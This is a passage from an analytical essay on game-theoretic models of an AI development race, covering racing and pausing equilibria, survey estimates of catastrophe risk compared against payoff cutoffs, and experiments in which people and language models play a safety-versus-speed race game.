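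The 2% depends on how fast racing makes profits grow. If α − β were 40% a year, the lower cutoff would be 20% a year, and the firms would rationally race despite a two-in-three chance of being destroyed within about five and a half years. They accept this risk because, in the model, they care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

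Firms that remember the past have more options than pacing and racing. When the hazard is between the two cutoffs and the discount rate is low enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both do better than they would by pacing. They also show that a low hazard makes perpetual racing the only outcome, whatever the firms remember, but only if the firms discount the future heavily. With α at 10% and β at 6%, the discount rate and the hazard would have to add up to more than 34% a year.

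They also put an upper bound on the chance of disaster by any given date, which holds in every equilibrium of their game. Each firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing at the right moments, because its rival also wants to avoid disaster. No equilibrium can therefore be so dangerous that a firm's profits fall below that payoff. If the most exposure this allows were equal to a hazard of 2% a year for ten years, the chance of disaster by then could be at most 18%. The bound holds only if the firms start level with safety research, g is above 0.5 and the discount rate is above α.

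### Progress that the rival can't see

AI companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. This lets a firm speed up secretly and build a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, the prisoner's dilemma returns, because each firm gains by cheating on an arrangement that both prefer to a race.

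In the running example, with a discount rate of 10%, pacing survives a delay of up to 2.2 years if the hazard is 2.5% a year, 4.8 years if it is 3%, and 12.5 years if it is 4%. At 5% or more, it survives any delay. These delays are long because profits grow slowly in the example. If growth, hazard and discounting were all ten times faster, the longest tolerable delays would be a tenth as long, or about three to fifteen months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator work inside the company.

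*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart. In the model, the danger comes from developing new capability, not from using it, so a firm that stops keeps its profits without further risk. The model fits the position that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic described at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard.

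If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but competition can lead them to develop further than either would alone. In one example, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 units of development, with a 44% chance of having caused a disaster by then. Two rivals could continue to about 3.5 units, which raises the chance to 78%. They go no further because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

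If each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Suppose instead that both firms would like to stop immediately if the other did, but each fears that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, there are equilibria in which both stop at once and others in which they race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is very fast.

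### Why Tan and Fudenberg and Koh disagree

Tan concludes that a worse disaster does not slow a race, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that firms slow down on their own when the hazard is high enough. Part of the difference is that Tan varies how bad the disaster is, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* varies the hazard and assumes that a disaster always costs a firm its future profits. A greater chance of misalignment does raise Tan's trigger, though not by much.

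The models are also more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Between the two cutoffs, a firm that is certain its rival will race does best to race too, and Tan assumes that certainty from the start. The models are incompatible only above the higher cutoff, where a leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model would slow down even if its rival kept racing.

Slowing down can make sense for that leader because it stays in front for a while, the danger depends only on the firm in front, and the leader keeps earning profits even after its rival catches up. In Tan's model, the rival can deploy the next moment, the first deployment decides everything, and the side that comes second gets almost nothing. Slowing down there lets the rival take the prize without reducing the danger.

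Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions fit companies that sell one model after another and can recover from being a few months behind, while Tan's assumptions fit a race between evenly matched rivals to build a single decisive system. If AI progress began as the first kind of race and ended as the second, restraint could work for years and then fail in the last few months.

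## The probabilities people believe and how players respond to risk

To use a cutoff, a government has to compare it with an estimate of the danger. Published estimates are easy to find, but most are of a different probability from the one a racing government needs.

### Which probability belongs in the calculation

The cutoffs apply to the deciding side's own estimate of how likely catastrophe is if it races. Expert estimates matter only if they change that estimate, and the rival's estimate is useful only for predicting what the rival will do. The deciding side must also estimate how likely catastrophe is if it holds back, because some of the danger may remain.

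Most surveys simply ask how likely a catastrophe is. A careful respondent then averages over futures with a race and futures without one:

answer = f × q + (1 − f) × z

Here f is the chance that a race happens, q is the probability of catastrophe if it does, and z is the probability of catastrophe under restraint. Two people can both put the overall probability of catastrophe at 10% for different reasons. Suppose one thinks f is 50%, q is 18% and z is 2%, while the other thinks q and z are both 10%, so that f makes no difference. With the values of the running example, and a rival who is sure to hold back, the first expects −80 from racing and −18 from restraint, and so should hold back. The second expects 0 from racing and −90 from restraint, and so should race.

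One reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some optimistic forecasters are probably assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates are not an argument against a ban. In the formula, their q could be high even though their f is low.

Experts do give different answers when the question specifies a policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI over the following five years. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continued as usual, and only five if governments and companies took practical precautions. This is the right kind of comparison, but "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than the ruin of both sides.

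The definition of the event matters just as much in other forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 70%. The 62% isn't comparable with a cutoff of 10%, which assumes a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. For an event that killed 50 people, D would be tiny and the cutoff close to 100%.

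### What AI researchers answer

The most widely cited figures come from a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The 1,321 who answered a question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

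AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that respondents were randomly given one of three versions of the question, and that the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the version. One version covered only the next hundred years. Anyone who gives 5% for a century should give at least 5% for all time, so that version supports the general figure.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports a lower quartile of 1%, so about a quarter of the researchers put the risk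 at 1% or less.

The median doubled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The mean is probably a better measure of how much researchers changed their minds. About nine in ten people invited did not reply. AI Impacts also thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

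None of the three versions asked what would happen in a race. Respondents could also count a permanent human dictatorship as "disempowerment", whereas in the models used here domination by a rival belongs in L, the cost of losing. Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk from a racing state's AI has the same weakness because it comes from surveys of this kind.

A small change of wording may matter, though the evidence for this is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a discussion at Harvard, using a version of the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added in brackets. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. But these people had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger, picked from bands instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years later, so the added word could account for much of the gap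 or almost none of it.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They prefer mutual restraint to the present race, so they don't see the game as deadlock. But players in a prisoner's dilemma have that preference too, so the result doesn't show whether the researchers would want their own country to stop alone.

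Language models give a similar number. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and the median answer was 10%. The models were trained on text that includes the published surveys, so their answers probably add little independent evidence.

### What individuals and the heads of laboratories say

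Some well-known researchers give higher figures than the typical survey respondent. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, a risk he considers absurdly high.

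Irving and Nanda gave these estimates in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the interviewers admit their sample is not representative, because they found people through their own contacts and members of safety teams are over-represented.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave the estimate closest to the quantity in the models. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. This estimate is conditional on a race, but a full calculation would also need his estimate for a world with a slowdown.

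The heads of the AI laboratories have been vaguer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke of a 20% chance of annihilation in a podcast interview in early 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind declined to give a number that summer, but said the risk was not zero and probably not negligible. None of them said how much the risk depended on whether companies kept racing.

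These public statements may not match what people privately believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives choose careful words for the press and express more fear in private. There could also be pressure to overstate the risk, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her for this reason, since a laboratory pays her.

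If Amodei's 25% were the probability of catastrophe from AI built in a race, a player with the running example's values would not want to race against rivals that held back. In the model of a halt, that player would hold back if it were at least 29% sure that its rival would too. A player with a 25% estimate could therefore still race if it had little trust in its competitors. Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would prefer a pause if everyone else paused.

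Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the extent to which the race is a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own. In the terms used here, he thinks S is above P. At his 50% probability of catastrophe, S is above P in the running example if a misaligned AI built by the loser has more than about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe that the winner's AI would not have caused.

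### What governments have said

In November 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. In July 2025, the White House published a national AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and China proposed an action plan for global AI governance that called for international cooperation. Neither government appears to have published a probability of catastrophe, so any estimate of the probability either one believes is a guess.

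Governments' spending doesn't reveal what probability they believe either. In the model of a halt, a government that expects its rival to race does better to race at any probability below 100%, so the same laboratories and data centres would make sense whether it put the risk at 1% or 40%. We could learn more from its attitude to a treaty with reliable inspections, because with the values of the running example it would gain by cheating if it put the risk at 1% but not if it put it at 40%.

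### The reported figures against three cutoffs

The table below compares these estimates with three cutoffs: 1% if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 50% if it is equally bad. The table treats each estimate as the probability of catastrophe if one side races, and assumes that mutual restraint is safe. It shows whether racing or holding back is better against a rival who is certain to hold back.

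| Estimate | Source | Cutoff 1% (D/W = 99) | Cutoff 10% (D/W = 9) | Cutoff 50% (D/W = 1) | D/W at which racing breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lower quartile, 2024 survey | Break-even | Race | Race | 99 |
| 5% | Median, 2023 survey | Hold back | Race | Race | 19 |
| 10% | Median, 2024 survey; Hinton | Hold back | Break-even | Race | 9 |
| 18.3% | Mean, 2024 survey | Hold back | Hold back | Race | 4.5 |
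| 25% | About a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave this or more | Hold back | Hold back | Race | 3 |
| 50% | Irving | Hold back | Hold back | Break-even | 1 |
| 70% | Williams | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | 0.4 |

Only the 70% estimate leads to the same choice in every column. About three-quarters of the researchers in the 2024 survey gave a probability of at least 1%, so most of them would hold back with a D/W of 99. With a D/W of 1, at most 26% of the researchers would hold back.

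The range of values for D/W matters even more than the range of probabilities. The cutoff compares the odds of catastrophe with the ratio of W to D, so the two ranges can be compared directly. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of the 2024 survey raises the odds of catastrophe from 1:99 to 1:3, a factor of 33. Going from the first column of the table to the third changes D/W by a factor of 99, so a government could know exactly what AI researchers believe and still not know whether to race.

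With a D/W of 9, the case for racing depends on whether the government uses the survey's median or its mean. The median is exactly at the cutoff. A government with no opinion of its own that trusts every respondent equally should use the mean, because weighting their answers equally gives the average. The mean is 18.3%, well above the typical answer, because a minority of researchers think catastrophe is likely. At that probability, a lone racer expects 81.7 − 164.7, or −83 points.

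The figures with a deadline can be converted to yearly hazards. Hinton's 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% within three years is about 40% a year. The numerical example in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has cutoffs of 2% and 5% a year. Hinton's figure is below both, in the range where players race, and Williams's is far above both, in the range where they pace. Faster growth in profits would raise both cutoffs.

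### People in a small AI race

Even if a government knew the probability of catastrophe and how much it valued each outcome, it might not act on them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether people respond to risk in the way that maximises their payoffs.

Their game grew out of the theoretical model in *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), in which a population of developers copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best strategy. When someone could win the race soon, developers who ignored safety tended to win, and at some levels of risk this left society worse off. When the race was long, society would have gained from more risk-taking under some conditions. The paper concluded that regulators need to know how long a race will last before they decide what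 to restrict.

For the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the website Prolific, of whom 340 finished. The participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each player also earned points in every round:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
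|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. The winner then risked a "setback" that wiped out all their points from the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

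As given earlier, two players who are always Safe each get R = 59 points, and two who are always Unsafe each expect P = 68(1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. A player who is always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe expects T = 121.6(1 − p), and the rival gets S = 5.4. Mutual Safe play becomes the better outcome at a maximum risk of 13.2%. Unsafe play stops being the better response to a Safe rival at 51.5%, and to an Unsafe rival at 92.1%.

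| Maximum risk | T | P | Game between the two constant strategies | Confidence needed that the rival is Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 61.2 | Deadlock | Even certainty is not enough | 64.0% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 27.2 | Assurance game | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 6.8 | Assurance game | 3% | 56.4% |

The fifth column applies the confidence formula to the experiment's payoffs. At a 90% risk, a player choosing between the two constant strategies should play Safe unless they are almost certain that the other player will play Unsafe. The participants still chose Unsafe in more than half of the rounds, about as often as at 60%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no evidence of this.

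The experiment can't show whether behaviour changes at the 13.2% cutoff, because no group played at a risk between it and the second cutoff, 51.5%. People chose Unsafe less often at 60% risk than at 10%, and the difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.049 after correction for multiple comparisons), but both cutoffs lie between those two risks. In theory, only the second cutoff should matter to an individual player. Between the two cutoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and always playing Unsafe still dominates always playing Safe.

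The 10% group also differed in other ways. Fernández Domingos and Han added it after seeing the first results and collected its data from November 2024 onwards. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In analyses that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the maximum risk had no significant effect on choices after the first round.

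The other player's previous move was a much better predictor. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times higher odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had chosen Unsafe than if the rival had chosen Safe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that this doesn't establish cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that came before it. The pattern still fits an assurance game, in which the best choice depends on what the rival does.

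Players who can react to each other also have better options than the two constant strategies. Against someone who always plays Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and then stay Safe. In a nine-round race, this wins the prize by half a step and earns about 99 points instead of 59, with a setback risk of only 10% even if the maximum risk is 90%. So always playing Safe is not an equilibrium when such strategies are available. When the maximum risk is 90%, the best strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, this loses the race by half a step but keeps about 17 points, compared with an expected 6.8 from playing Unsafe from the start.

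The last result depends on the rule that only a winner can suffer a setback. Coming second in the experiment protects a player from the danger, but a country that loses an AI race would have no protection from the winner's misaligned system. The cutoff of 92.1% exists because of the protection in the experiment. If a winner's setback had also wiped out the loser's points, Unsafe would have been the better choice against an Unsafe rival at every risk below 100%, as in the model of a halt.

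The evolutionary model predicts a much sharper response to risk than the participants showed. At its main setting, it predicts almost 100% Unsafe play at the two lower risks and about 2% at the highest. To bring it close to the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make imitation so weak that a player would switch to a strategy earning 50 points more only 62% of the time. At that setting, the model explains little about why people chose as they did.

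### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and was 56% for people. The table gives the figures by level of risk for five of the models (20 players per cell) and for the human participants after the first round.

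| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100% | 100% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The three Gemini models became steadily more cautious as the risk rose, unlike the human participants. The two GPT models barely reacted. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe nearly every time at a 10% risk and almost never at 90%. It chose Unsafe 33% of the time on average over the three risk levels, which suggests that it was already choosing Safe at 60%. This fits a switch at the 51.5% cutoff, but a switch at 15% would give the same results.

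A model whose choices appear to follow the payoffs may not have calculated them. Pham and colleagues tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The researchers did not test the seven models in the main comparison this way.

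Instructions also affected the models far more than attitudes to risk affected people. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious, models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. The human participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a gambling task before the race, had almost no connection with how they played. A simulation in which language models stand in for governments could therefore mostly reproduce whatever its designer wrote about those governments.

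### What small games can show about states

The participants in the human experiment had little money at stake. The prize for winning was worth £2, and the bonus for the whole session could not exceed £5, on top of a fixed payment of £2. A player who ignored a 90% risk lost at most a few pounds and may have enjoyed the gamble, so we can't infer that a head of state would ignore a 90% risk of extinction.

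The ratio of losses to gains was also very different. Compared with mutual Safe play, an Unsafe player who beat a Safe rival without a setback gained 62.6 points, and one who had a setback lost 59. D/W was therefore about 0.94, close to the ratio in the last of the three cutoff columns above. The experiment provides no evidence about a contest in which catastrophe is nine or 99 times as bad as winning is good.

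Participants also knew the exact maximum risk, couldn't talk to each other, and decided within two minutes. A government has no agreed probability, but it has advisers, intelligence about its rival, and years to negotiate. Some of these differences would encourage restraint and others would discourage it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether states would race more or less than the participants did.

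The experiment can test whether people choose according to the payoffs. If they did, raising the risk from 60% to 90% should have made them much more cautious, and it didn't. This is a reason to doubt that a government would change course as soon as its risk estimate passed a cutoff. Players were also influenced by their rival's last move, which is a reason for historians to check whether one side's build-up followed the other's in real arms races.

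An experiment could resemble the AI race more closely without higher stakes. The experimenter could give each player £9, let a lone racer win £1 more, and have a setback take all the money from both players. The assurance cutoff would then be 10%, as in the running example, and testing groups at setback probabilities of 5%, 9%, 11% and 20% would show whether people change their behaviour near it. Losing £9 is far less frightening than extinction, but this test would include the shared loss that the earlier experiment left out.
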